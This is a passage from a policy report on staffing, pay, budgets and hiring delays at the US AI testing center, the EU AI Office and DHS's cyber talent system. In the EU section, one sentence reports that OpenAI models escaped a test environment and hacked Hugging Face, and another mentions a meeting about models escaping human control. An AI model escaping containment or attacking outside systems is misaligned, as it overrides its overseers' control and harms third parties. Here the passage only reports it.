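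Recruits file a confidential list of their financial interests within 30 days of starting and again every year. Filing after the start date saves time, but the criminal ban on working on matters that affect their own shares applies from the first day. A recruit could test models at the center for a month before ethics officials see what he or she owns.

### NIST's pay bands

In 1986 Congress told NIST to design its own experimental personnel system, and in 1996 it extended the experiment indefinitely. The system groups the ordinary federal grades into broad bands, which gives managers more room to set starting salaries and reward good work. The technical job above was open at bands IV and V. Judging by the experience each requires, these match grades 13 to 15 of the main federal scale, which paid about $120,600 to $195,200 in Washington in 2025.

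Band V starts at almost the same salary as the highest level in AISI's research scientist notice and ends about $14,000 higher, at the same ceiling as the main pay scale. A recruit at the top of band V would earn 39% of a $500,000 industry package.

### Fifteen appointments outside the pay rules

Congress raised that ceiling for a few people in 2022. A section of the U.S. Code, *Hiring critical technical experts* (2024), lets NIST appoint up to fifteen scientists, engineers and other professionals regardless of the usual laws on appointment, job classification and pay. Their basic salary can be as high as the vice president's official salary, which was $289,400 in 2025, 48% above the ordinary ceiling and 58% of the industry median. The section requires no notice or ranking, so NIST could in principle make an offer the day after an interview, at a salary that AISI does not match for its scientists.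 The background check and the rules on shares would still apply.

It is unclear how much the center has used this power. The fifteen places are for all of NIST, which had about 3,400 employees in early 2025 and also does research on other subjects, including computer chips and quantum physics. NIST does not seem to publish how many of the places it has filled, or with whom. By contrast, Britain's regulator twice a year names the best-paid people whom AISI hires under its class approval.

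There is one weak hint that the center has not relied on the fifteen places. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants the center to have more money, has estimated the cost of what the center would need. It says senior researchers and team leaders will need salaries above the ordinary ceiling and suggests paying them through senior scientific posts and a separate category of federal appointment, but it does not mention the fifteen places.

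The power expires on 9 August 2027, and the section does not specify what happens then to the salaries of people NIST has already appointed. Someone starting in early December 2026 would have about eight months before the power expired, and a careful candidate would want a written answer before accepting the job.

In February 2026, four senators from both parties introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952), which would extend the power until 30 December 2035 and double the fifteen places to thirty. Thirty is still modest for NIST, which Congress allowed to bring in up to 200 temporary experts or consultants a year between 2007 and 2010 for urgent or short-term research.

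The bill would also write the center into law and have it help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices. The center would assess AI systems using public information or whatever companies chose to provide, so it would gain no power to demand a model. Each year, inspectors general would have to count the outside fellows and consultants who work for agencies under the act and find out who pays them. The clause on the thirty special appointments has no such requirement, although those appointees would be among the highest-paid staff at NIST.

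If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it, with about seven months left before the existing power lapses.

### How many people the budget can pay for

The center does not seem to publish a staff count either. The best public clue is Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which put AISI's staff at more than three times the American center's. That implies the center had fewer than 67 people if AISI had about 200, the figure in its June job notice, or fewer than 33 if AISI had roughly 100, the New York Times count.

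The budget points to the lower end of that range. In fiscal 2026 the center had about $15 million. Congress provided $10 million, and the other $5 million was half of a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends federal agencies money for technology projects. According to IFP, the loan covered only part of the center's mission, mainly evaluating models and developing guidance on managing their risks.

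IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for every employee and multiplies it by 1.8, a figure from NIST's accounts, to cover benefits, offices and administration. This gives about $350,000 per employee. IFP then adds 10% for other overheads, and on top of that 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. If those percentages apply to the whole payroll, each employee costs about $454,000 a year. The table applies that figure to various proposed budgets.

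| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | Staff it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's appropriation for 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | The same plus half the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | Ceiling that House appropriators set | 44 |
| $26 million | IFP's "limited" center | 57 |
| $27 million | President's request for 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's "equipped" center | 185 |
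| $100 million | Draft House bill | 220 |

These are estimates, and they exclude any staff on loan from other organisations. Still, a budget for 33 people is consistent with a center less than a third the size of AISI.

IFP's limited center would run basic tests on new American and foreign models for the gravest risks, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, and set some baseline standards. It could do little with industry or foreign partners. The equipped center could do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigns to it, including working with the intelligence agencies on foreign AI projects and helping to set up a body through which companies would share reports of AI-enabled attacks.

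The lower estimate is more convincing. The administration requested almost the same amount in its own budget, before the spring 2026 release of two models with strong hacking abilities, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The $84 million estimate depends more on judgment. IFP asked people at leading testing organisations what the work would take and compared the answers with staffing at AISI and similar bodies, so it is unsurprising that its equipped center is about AISI's size.

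Some of IFP's cost assumptions may even be too low. Its flat salary of $195,200 is more than administrators cost but less than senior researchers would want. IFP also expects that the center's tests, once built, can run for many years without a major update, which looks optimistic because new models often outgrow old tests. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does. This comparison is less persuasive because testing a model costs about the same regardless of the government's size.

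Using the fifteen special appointments to raise existing staff from $195,200 to the vice president's salary would add $1.4 million a year to the payroll, which the center might manage. Hiring fifteen more people at the higher salary would cost about $7.8 million with IFP's multiplier, more than three quarters of the annual appropriation. The center could therefore use the pay exemption to help keep its best people, but not to grow.

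Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who sponsors a bill to make the center permanent, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supports giving it more resources, according to FedScoop. Transformer reported that House members had tried to put much more money into another bill, but a House rule limited them to the $20 million ceiling. The loan was for fiscal years 2025 and 2026, the second of which ended on 30 September. The Associated Press report that ABC News carried in November put the center's allocation at $10 million a year, so its funding may have fallen by a third.

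NIST could probably fund the $16 million increase in the president's request from its existing budget. IFP puts the account that funds NIST's laboratories at about $1.1 billion, of which roughly 70% is flexible. The increase would take about 2% of the flexible part. Other NIST laboratories would lose that money, but the sum is small enough that the center's size looks like a choice by the department's leaders as much as a limit set by Congress.

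### Dismissals and departures

In early 2024, before the institute had a full leadership team, NIST staff threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, according to two anonymous sources in VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher*. Christiano had led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and many worry about catastrophic risks from AI. A ranked competition would have given sceptical colleagues some evidence of how he got the job, though it would not have settled an argument about his views. Christiano took the post anyway, and Transformer reported in July 2026 that he was still head of AI safety.

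Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, announced in early February 2025 that she was leaving. About two weeks later, Axios' *Scoop* reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, about one in seven of its staff, and that the cuts would gut the institute. The planned dismissals covered employees on probation, who are easier to fire and who made up most of the institute's staff because it was only about a year old. Meyer wrote that the cuts might be fatal to the institute.

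The dismissals of early 2025 evidently did not empty the institute, though the first reports had predicted they would. Two people familiar with its work told Transformer in July 2026 that it was still testing frontier models and doing research, as it had since the Biden administration. Nobody seems to have published how many staff it lost in early 2025, and the Associated Press mentions later departures without giving a number.

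The episode still matters for recruitment because a testing body that hires quickly has many new staff, who have the least job protection. Direct hire does not change that. The trial period in the center's later job notice weakens their protection slightly, since a manager now has to act to keep a recruit, whereas previously recruits stayed unless a manager acted to remove them.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the center. He lasted four days, according to Transformer. The government technology news site MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to allow unrestricted military use of its models, and the defense secretary had declared it a supply-chain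 risk. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gave a milder account, in which the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining, and an official thanked him for his willingness to serve.

In both versions, the department chose Burns and then dropped him within days, and the milder one includes no reason. His work for Anthropic was publicly known. If the Post is right, the people with a veto looked at his background only after the department had appointed him. That is a risk of hiring quickly without asking them first.

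Burns had reportedly sold his Anthropic shares. Ian Hogarth also gave up shares to work at AISI, but he has kept his position there. Experts with valuable shares who get an offer from CAISI now have to consider that they could lose both the shares and the job within a week. A higher salary would only partly compensate for that risk, and a faster appointment would not help.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, replaced Burns but resigned in July after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop* of July 2026, a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, and the Commerce Department expected to name a new director within weeks. Arvind Raman, director of NIST since 30 June, took over as acting head while continuing to run the whole agency.

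On 8 November, more than 100 days later, the center still had no permanent director. AISI took at most 96 days to advertise for a director and announce one. If Fall's job really was temporary from the start, the delay looks worse, because the department would have known since April that it needed someone else. The law did not cause this delay, since the department was able to appoint Fall within days of dropping Burns.

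### The halt to published assessments

In June 2026 the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models, Transformer reported. On 26 June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote about the halt to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. He noted that reports of the halt came soon after a 2 June executive order on AI security, which gave instructions to the Treasury secretary and the heads of two security agencies. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) presented the letter as a matter of American competitiveness. Members of Congress were still asking about the halt in August.

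The halt was partial. NIST still lists the center's assessment of GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, and its list of the center's news includes an item on the model's successor, GLM-5.3, which came out in August. The center has also published guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and it is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people do harmful or useful tasks. The restriction seems to fall mainly on assessments of American companies' models, the ones that other governments and the public have most reason to want.

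The center's work is hard to judge because few of its results are public. Transformer found that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and its sister model Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered and none from the American center. The American team may have found less, or it may have given its results privately to the government or the companies. Either way, an engineer who took a pay cut partly to do work that others could read and use has lost part of the reward, and a candidate comparing the two bodies can see AISI's results but very few of CAISI's.

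The halt also fits a wider pattern of officials making little use of the center's expertise. The center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department restricted its export in 2026, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. Transformer concluded that the tests had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

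### The plan to move officials to the White House

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributed the story to the news site The Information. A White House official told the site that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to where decisions about AI are made. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center.

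On a favourable reading, the move would fix the center's lack of influence. Its tests of Anthropic's model seem to have had little effect on the outcome, and moving closer to the president's advisers might change that. Some people told the Associated Press that the center could gain prominence and perhaps funding, and Kratsios has already backed more resources for it. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

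Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, and recent history gives them some grounds. The Post reported that the White House objected to Burns. The center stopped publishing assessments about two months after Kratsios and Cairncross began helping to manage it, and Budd sent his complaint to them, presumably because he thought they could reverse the halt. None of this shows who ordered the halt, but the timing makes it harder to believe that closer White House involvement protects the center's independence.

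For now the critics have the better evidence. The balance would shift if the center resumed publishing assessments of American models, including unflattering ones, or if it got a larger budget, which a White House that valued its work could easily push for.

The move would also take three senior people out of a small organisation. They would be 9% of a staff of 33, or about 5% of a staff of 66. If they spend their days advising the White House, other people will have to direct the tests.

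### Whether speed, money or politics holds the center back

Hiring speed affects the center's size much less than its budget does. If a recruit stays the full four years, eliminating the average 101-day hiring time would give the center about 7% more of that person's time. Raising funding from $15 million to the $27 million in the president's request would pay for nearly 80% more people. The center may also lose good candidates who accept other offers while they wait, but there are no public figures on how many. Speed matters more in an emergency, such as the sudden arrival of a model with new hacking abilities, though even direct hire would probably be too slow then.

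Money limits how many testers the center can employ. At IFP's cost per person, the 2026 budget paid for about 33 people, and the center seems to have had roughly that many. More hiring powers without more money would let it fill the same few posts a little sooner. AISI, by contrast, had both a hiring shortcut and a much larger budget.

The center has also lost two directors and much of its public voice to political instability. But its technical team has kept working, and Christiano has stayed through a change of president and a change of name. This is a reason to fund the center even while its leadership is unsettled, though extra testers would be much less useful if nobody outside the government could read their findings and nobody inside acted on them. A law making the center permanent would help, because only Congress could then abolish it, but the law alone would not stop a president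 from replacing the director after four days.

On balance, a lack of money does more than political instability to limit how much testing the center can do, but instability does more to limit the value of that testing. Instability is also harder to fix, because Congress could supply the money in one budget, while senior experts will remember what happened to Burns for some time.

A testing body can use these shortcuts, and CAISSI already uses direct hire. Other governments could copy the fifteen special appointments fairly easily, because a small fixed number limits both the cost and the room for favouritism, but they should publish the appointees' names, or at least how many there are. CAISSI has little time left to make special appointments. If one took as long as the average federal hire, NIST would have to open the search by the end of April 2027 to have someone in post before the power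 expires.

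## European Union: contract staff at the AI Office

The AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three testing bodies and some of the most rigid hiring rules. The European Commission has hired the office's technical specialists on temporary contracts to avoid the slow open competition for permanent posts. This has brought in some strong researchers, but hiring is still slow and the pay is low. When the office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, its two key units had about a third of the staff that one of the AI Act's negotiators had asked for.

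### Temporary agents and contract agents

EU institutions have two main kinds of non-permanent staff. Temporary agents fill vacant posts or do highly specialised work, and are on the same grades as permanent officials. Contract agents add capacity where there are too few officials, and are on a separate, lower pay scale.

The European Commission's *Make a Difference* (2025), a vacancy notice for a team leader in the AI Office's regulation unit, describes how the Commission hires a temporary agent. The Commission first offers the post to its own officials, officials of other EU institutions and people who have already passed a competition. It can hire an outsider only if none of them is the best fit. A panel then picks a few applicants to interview based on their CVs and forms, and the person it chooses must supply documents and pass a medical check.

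An outsider starts at the grade set for a recent or planned competition in the same field. If there is none, they start at AD5, the usual entry grade for graduates. The Commission can raise the starting grade to AD6 or AD7, based partly on labour market conditions, and to AD8 only in very exceptional circumstances. The team leader needed at least five years of legal experience, including four leading people, and could still have started at AD5. The first contract lasts one to three years, and the Commission can extend it once for up to two more.

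The Commission relies mostly on contract agents for its enforcement team. In July 2026 it published a call for about 40 of them, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (European Commission, 2026). Candidates register in the EU recruitment office's database and fill in a separate form, which the Commission stores. When a vacancy comes up, staff search the stored forms for the best matches and invite those candidates to an interview, a set of computer-based tests, or both. Candidates must pass the tests before they can start, but passing does not guarantee a job.

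The tests for contract staff are multiple-choice and mostly measure general reasoning. Britain's AISI tests technical applicants on the skills they will use in the job. A reasoning test could put off an engineer who is very good at breaking a model's safeguards, and a good score is weak evidence that someone can do the work.

Technology specialists, legal officers and operations specialists join function group IV (grades 13 to 18), the highest of the four groups for contract agents. Paralegals join group III (grades 8 to 12). Previous experience determines the grade within the group. The first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can renew it for up to six years in total. The first nine months are probationary, so a specialist who moves to Brussels has three months left on the first contract after passing probation.

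### Pay

The Commission gave no salaries in the 2026 call. It did give examples for a similar call in 2024, and artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website run by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, has preserved them. A specialist with two years of experience who moved to Brussels with a partner would take home about €4,180 a month. With more than five years of experience, the same specialist would take home €4,670, or €6,170 if they also had two small children. The children therefore added about three times as much to take-home pay as the extra experience did.

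The lowest of these figures comes to about €50,000 (£44,000) a year after tax. AISI's lowest salary for research scientists, £85,000, leaves about £60,000 after British income tax and national insurance. EU pay has probably risen a little since 2024, but not by enough to close that gap. Transformer found AI Office job notices in 2025 offering between $55,000 and $120,000, which is 11% to 24% of the $500,000 median package at AI companies. EU staff pay a modest EU tax instead of national income tax, so the after-tax gap with AI companies is somewhat smaller.

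The Commission cannot fix this alone, because EU pay scales are part of the staff rules, which the European Parliament and the member states would have to amend. AISI's allowance needed only the British government's agreement. The Commission does have some discretion over the grades of temporary agents, since it can cite the labour market to justify AD6 or AD7.

### Why candidates drop out

The 2024 call closed on 27 March, and the Commission expected to hold interviews from late spring to autumn. Some applicants therefore waited about two months for an interview and others perhaps six. Risto Uuk, who leads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that some potential recruits had taken other jobs in the meantime.

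The 2026 call may be slower still. It closed on 8 September 2026 for jobs starting during 2027, so the earliest recruits will wait about 115 days after the deadline. If the Commission spreads the starts evenly over the year, the average wait will be nearly ten months. The Commission has also reserved the right to postpone or cancel the hiring, depending on the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. However, it is collecting candidates before it has vacancies, as AISI does, which should shorten the time from vacancy to offer if those candidates are still available.

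The eligibility rules also limit who can apply. Contract agents must have a thorough knowledge of one EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another. They must also be EU citizens, whereas many of AISI's technical recruits need no particular citizenship. EU law lets the Commission authorise exceptions to the citizenship rule, but the Commission offered none in the 2026 call. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small, and that many of the best people go to the United States or to cities such as London, Paris and Amsterdam rather than Brussels.

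National balance is a softer constraint. In *Make a Difference* (2026), a July notice for an administrative assistant, the European Commission particularly encourages applicants from 14 under-represented countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Poland. It also promises to hire strictly on merit and reserves no posts by nationality. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thinks the pressure for national balance is an unwritten political preference. Transformer reported that this pressure has slowed hiring, but the size of the effect is hard to judge. Encouraging more Germans to apply could well help.

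The assistant's possible duties included helping to recruit the enforcement team. Applications closed on 17 August 2026, two weeks after the enforcement powers took effect.

Even so, the office has attracted some people any testing body would want. Jan Brauner came from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI.

### Staff numbers

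The Commission planned for 140 staff when it set up the office in May 2024, and still had to recruit about 80 of them, according to Euronews (2024). That December, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act, complained in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) that only about 30 people were working on the Act. He wanted more than 200 in the regulation and safety units by the end of 2025. The later figures come from a parliamentary answer, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, and from Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

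| Date | Whole office | Staff on the AI Act | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | about 60 | not given | Euronews |
| December 2024 | about 85 | about 30 | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | over 125 | not given | Transformer |
| Mid-2026 | over 140 | over 40 in the safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| August 2026 | not given | 71 in the two units | Politis |

The growth includes 27 technology specialists the Commission recruited in two rounds in 2024. The office took about two years to reach its originally planned size, a net gain of three or four people a month. AISI's technical team alone grew at about that rate in its first two years. In autumn 2025 the Commission planned to add 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to about 160. It evidently missed that target, unless the figure of "over 140" is well below the actual total.

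The 71 people in the two units are more than double the 30 Voss counted, but only 36% of his target of 200. The 40 or so new posts would bring the total to about 111, or 56% of the target. If the Commission kept adding 40 a year and nobody left, the units would reach 200 in early 2030, four years after his deadline. The specialists from the 2024 rounds would start to reach their six-year limit at about the same time.

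Voss is a politician arguing for a bigger budget, and he chose 200 partly because the Commission had promised that many staff to enforce its law on online platforms. But others have reached similar conclusions. The policy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The office's workload is also growing. Since July 2026 it has had sole charge of AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. When the Commission proposed centralising this enforcement in November 2025, it wanted 53 more staff for that work and for a scheme for companies to test AI systems under supervision, according to MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*.

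At the launch, ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described an additional 38 people who would begin monitoring companies, which could give the impression that they had already been hired. They would probably fill the contract posts in the July call, which the Commission does not expect to fill before 2027. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people.

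### The two empty senior posts

The office opened in June 2024 without a head of its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. These were the only leadership posts still vacant, and the Commission did not expect to announce appointments before that summer, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024).

The AI Office's safety unit waited 18 months for its head, Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy. Bertuzzi (2025) reported his appointment on 19 December 2025 in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*.

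The Commission took about two years to find a lead scientific adviser for the AI Office. It looked among its own officials, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, argued that an official with the right credentials would be hard to find, and that the office would struggle to attract scientists without a respected scientist at the top. The Commission advertised the post in late 2024 and received dozens of applications, but the post was still empty the following May, Euronews (2025) reported.

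In summer 2026 the Commission appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on proving that automated systems behave as intended, as the AI Office's lead scientific advisor. According to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*, he will support the scientific assessment of general-purpose models. The critics got the outside scientist they wanted, but the appointment came about 19 months after applications closed. Low pay alone can't explain the delay, because dozens of people had applied knowing roughly what the Commission pays.

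### The legal deadlines and the Commission's defence

Makers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. That gave the AI Office a year to prepare. It had no safety head, scientific adviser or panel of outside experts at the start of that year and had all three by the end, but its 40 extra staff will arrive between five and seventeen months after the enforcement powers took effect.

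The Commission's question-and-answer page describes how it used the year to gather information from model makers and hold "technical compliance dialogues" with them to improve how they handle risk. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave the staff figures for mid-2026 in reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament. He had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. She said that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency was helping. The office has also put out a tender for technical help from outside firms.

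The record since August gives her some support. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The same newsletter describes an open letter from several campaign groups and researchers who want the EU to build the capacity to check what companies tell it, including their evaluation results. The staff shortage matters most for this checking, because it takes engineers who can run the tests themselves, while a few lawyers are enough to send a request.

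The office also faces a legal question that hiring more engineers would not settle. When OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, the Commission's authority was unclear because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) attributes this point to The New York Times, which also blamed limited staff and money for holding back enforcement.

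### The scientific panel

The AI Act also gives the office a panel of independent experts, who keep their ordinary jobs. The Commission can ask them how to evaluate models or which models pose systemic risks, and can appoint individual members to carry out evaluations. Members can also send the office a formal alert about a dangerous model on their own initiative.

The Commission was slow to set up the panel. It took applications from 16 June to 14 September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. It announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 260 days after applications closed. That is more than twice as long as the average US federal hire takes from start to finish. Now that the panel exists, the office can consult it quickly. On 9 October the Commission held a special meeting with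 it about models escaping human control.

The panel's biggest advantage is its looser citizenship rule. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* reserves four-fifths of the places for nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which leaves up to twelve for everyone else. The European Commission lists eleven members from other countries, including the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. None of them could take one of the 40 contract jobs without also holding an EU nationality.

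However, the panel cannot replace staff. The Commission pays members only when it asks them to lead or contribute to a task, and normally appoints no more than three to each. Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are apparently unpaid. More than half the panel must approve an alert, which means persuading 31 people who have other jobs. If a task's lead expert wants the Commission to demand information from a company, a third of the panel must support the request. These thresholds protect companies from one expert's grudge, but they will be hard to meet in the few days or weeks that testers often get with a new model.

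Members of the scientific panel may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare their interests on a form attached to the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025). The form covers jobs, consulting, unpaid posts and advisory roles over the past five years, as well as research funding for the member or the member's institution. Members also list current investments of more than €10,000 in any one company in the field, patents that the panel's work could affect, and relevant interests of their spouse, children and parents. The Commission publishes the forms but takes steps to keep them out of search engine results.

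A declared interest does not automatically exclude an applicant. Miles Brundage, for example, is on the panel although he left OpenAI in 2024, well within the five-year period. The Commission can reject an applicant with a declared interest, or appoint them but bar them from certain meetings, drafting work or votes. It can dismiss a member who breaks the rules, a much milder penalty than the prison term in the US conflict-of-interest law.

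The Irish Council for Civil Liberties wanted the Commission to exclude people with conflicts of interest from the panel rather than manage the conflicts. Its paper *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) argued that AI companies had spent years funding academics to influence regulators. It also warned that companies could get decisions overturned in court if the panel was not impartial, as had happened in a pharmaceuticals case that March. That is a serious risk for an office that can impose fines. The panel is large enough for the Commission to leave out a conflicted member and still find someone qualified, which a testing body with a handful of senior staff often can't do. Exclusion makes most sense for members who evaluate a particular company's model, since the company is most likely to challenge their work.

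Abate was still on the Commission's list of panel members in November 2026, after the Commission had appointed him as its adviser. The panel is supposed to take no instructions from anyone, so he should probably give up one of the two roles if he has not already.

### What a testing body could use

The AI Office already uses these contracts, which can last up to six years, longer than AISI's two-year terms or the four years NIST can offer. The Commission could improve them without new legislation by offering technical specialists longer first contracts, allowing some exceptions to the citizenship rule and making more use of grades AD6 and AD7. Replacing the reasoning test with a technical one would probably require changing the selection rules, but it would do more to help the office choose the right people.

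The panel is easier for other governments to copy, because it needs no new pay scale and its members don't have to move or leave their jobs. A government that wants a panel should recruit members well before it needs their advice. It should also keep a reserve list of qualified applicants, as the Commission does, so that it can replace a member without a new search.

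## The Homeland Security Department's custom pay and hiring system for cyber experts

The European Commission cannot change the pay scales that hold back the AI Office, but the US Congress exempted the Department of Homeland Security from the equivalent rules for cybersecurity experts in December 2014. The department, which helps defend federal computer networks, could now create jobs for these experts, fill them and set their salaries without regard to the usual laws. It designed a new personnel system from scratch, the Cybersecurity Talent Management System (CTMS), which opened almost seven years later, in November 2021. The system has since hired several hundred people, fewer than the 2,000 planned.

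### What the system changed

An ordinary federal agency defines a job, grades it by its duties, and pays whoever gets it according to that grade. Under the regulation that set up its system, *Cybersecurity Talent Management System* (2021), the Department of Homeland Security starts with the person instead. It tests applicants' skills, places each successful one at a work level, sets a salary that takes into account what other employers pay, and then matches the recruit to an assignment.

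Applicants must reach a set score at every stage of testing. The rules in force in July 2026, set out in eCFR's *Cybersecurity Talent Management System (CTMS)* (2021), also let the department accept a peer-reviewed paper, a patent or a prize from a federal cybersecurity competition as evidence of skill. A similar rule at CAISI would help AI researchers, because recent PhD graduates applying there have to present their research as work experience. Veterans who pass the CTMS tests get some credit in the final selection but no fixed advantage in a ranking.

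Applicants who pass go into a "talent pool" and stay eligible for up to a year, according to a job notice on USAJOBS. A manager with a vacancy can choose from the pool without advertising again.

At launch, salaries could reach $255,800, then the vice president's salary, or more in limited circumstances, according to FCW's *DHS stands up new excepted service for cyber talent* (2021). NIST's fifteen special appointments have the same kind of ceiling, but Congress did not limit the number of CTMS jobs. Raises depend on what a person contributes, not on length of service alone. The department does not seem to publish the salaries it has paid. In mid-2024, more than half of CTMS staff were at entry or developmental level, so most probably earned well below the ceiling.

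Recruits join the "excepted service", the part of the civil service outside the ordinary competitive rules. They get either a renewable term of up to three years or an open-ended appointment. Either way, they spend three years on probation, while most federal recruits spend one.

### Why it took seven years

The department took more than a year to begin, forming its design team in early 2016. The law required it to write regulations in coordination with OPM. Public consultation caused none of the delay, because personnel rules are exempt from the requirement to consult the public first, and the department was still collecting comments when the system opened.

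Design seems to have taken most of the time. Having dropped the federal grades, the department had to replace everything that depended on them. It identified the skills its cybersecurity work needed, studied the job market, defined work levels, set salary ranges for them and built the tests. It also needed its own methods for giving raises, reviewing performance and keeping records, and presumably software to run them. The department says running the system takes a team with expertise in pay design, labour-market analysis, test development and psychometrics, the science of measuring people's abilities.

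The work cost about $49 million in fiscal 2016 to 2020 and $13 million in 2021, or $62 million before the department hired anyone. That averages about $10.3 million a year, slightly more than Congress gave CAISSI for all its work in 2026.

Eric Hysen, then the department's chief information officer, told a House committee that removing one step from the hiring process or adding a pay grade would not have made the department competitive, so it attempted real civil service reform (Hysen, 2024, *Testimony of Eric Hysen*). He also conceded that the launch had taken too long.

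The Pentagon's experience suggests that Homeland Security could have moved faster. A 1996 law had already given the Pentagon similar freedom for its intelligence staff, and Congress reused that law's wording for Homeland Security. In November 2015 Congress gave the Pentagon similar freedom for cyber staff, and the Pentagon had set up a system under the newer law by the time Homeland Security published its regulation in August 2021. The Pentagon had the advantage of long practice with its intelligence staff. But Homeland Security's advisory council had recommended in 2012 that the department get the same flexibility as the National Security Agency, and the department could have borrowed an existing system and improved it later.

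### Hires against targets

The first two rows of the table come from two Nextgov/FCW articles, *Much-hyped effort to help DHS land cyber talent is slow* (2022) and *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023), and the third comes from Hysen. The last row is the assessment of the department's inspector general, as reported in FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge*.

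| Date | Hires since November 2021 | Target or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | about 4 | 150 offers by the end of September 2022 |
| April 2023 | 80 | the same 150 offers, already overdue |
| May 2024 | 189, from 345 offers | "aggressive targets", which Hysen said the department had missed |
| After mid-2025 | several hundred | 2,000 hires |

The department added people at a roughly steady rate, although Hysen described the growth as exponential. It added 76 in the eight months to April 2023, or 9.5 a month, and 109 in the next thirteen months, or 8.4 a month. Hiring may have sped up slightly if the 2023 figure included people who had accepted but not yet started. At 8.4 a month, the department would have needed another 18 years from May 2024 to reach 2,000.

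Too few applicants was not the problem, since nearly 25,000 people had applied by then. About one in 70 received an offer.

Hysen's other encouraging figure was a two-year retention rate of 94%, against 80% in the technology industry. The figure is probably the share of all recruits who were still there, more than half of whom had joined in the previous thirteen months. It cannot be the share who stayed for two years, because the system had hired only about four people by August 2022. At most about four could therefore have served two years by May 2024, and a group that small cannot have a 94% retention rate. Hysen said that the department needed more years of data.

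### How long a hire takes

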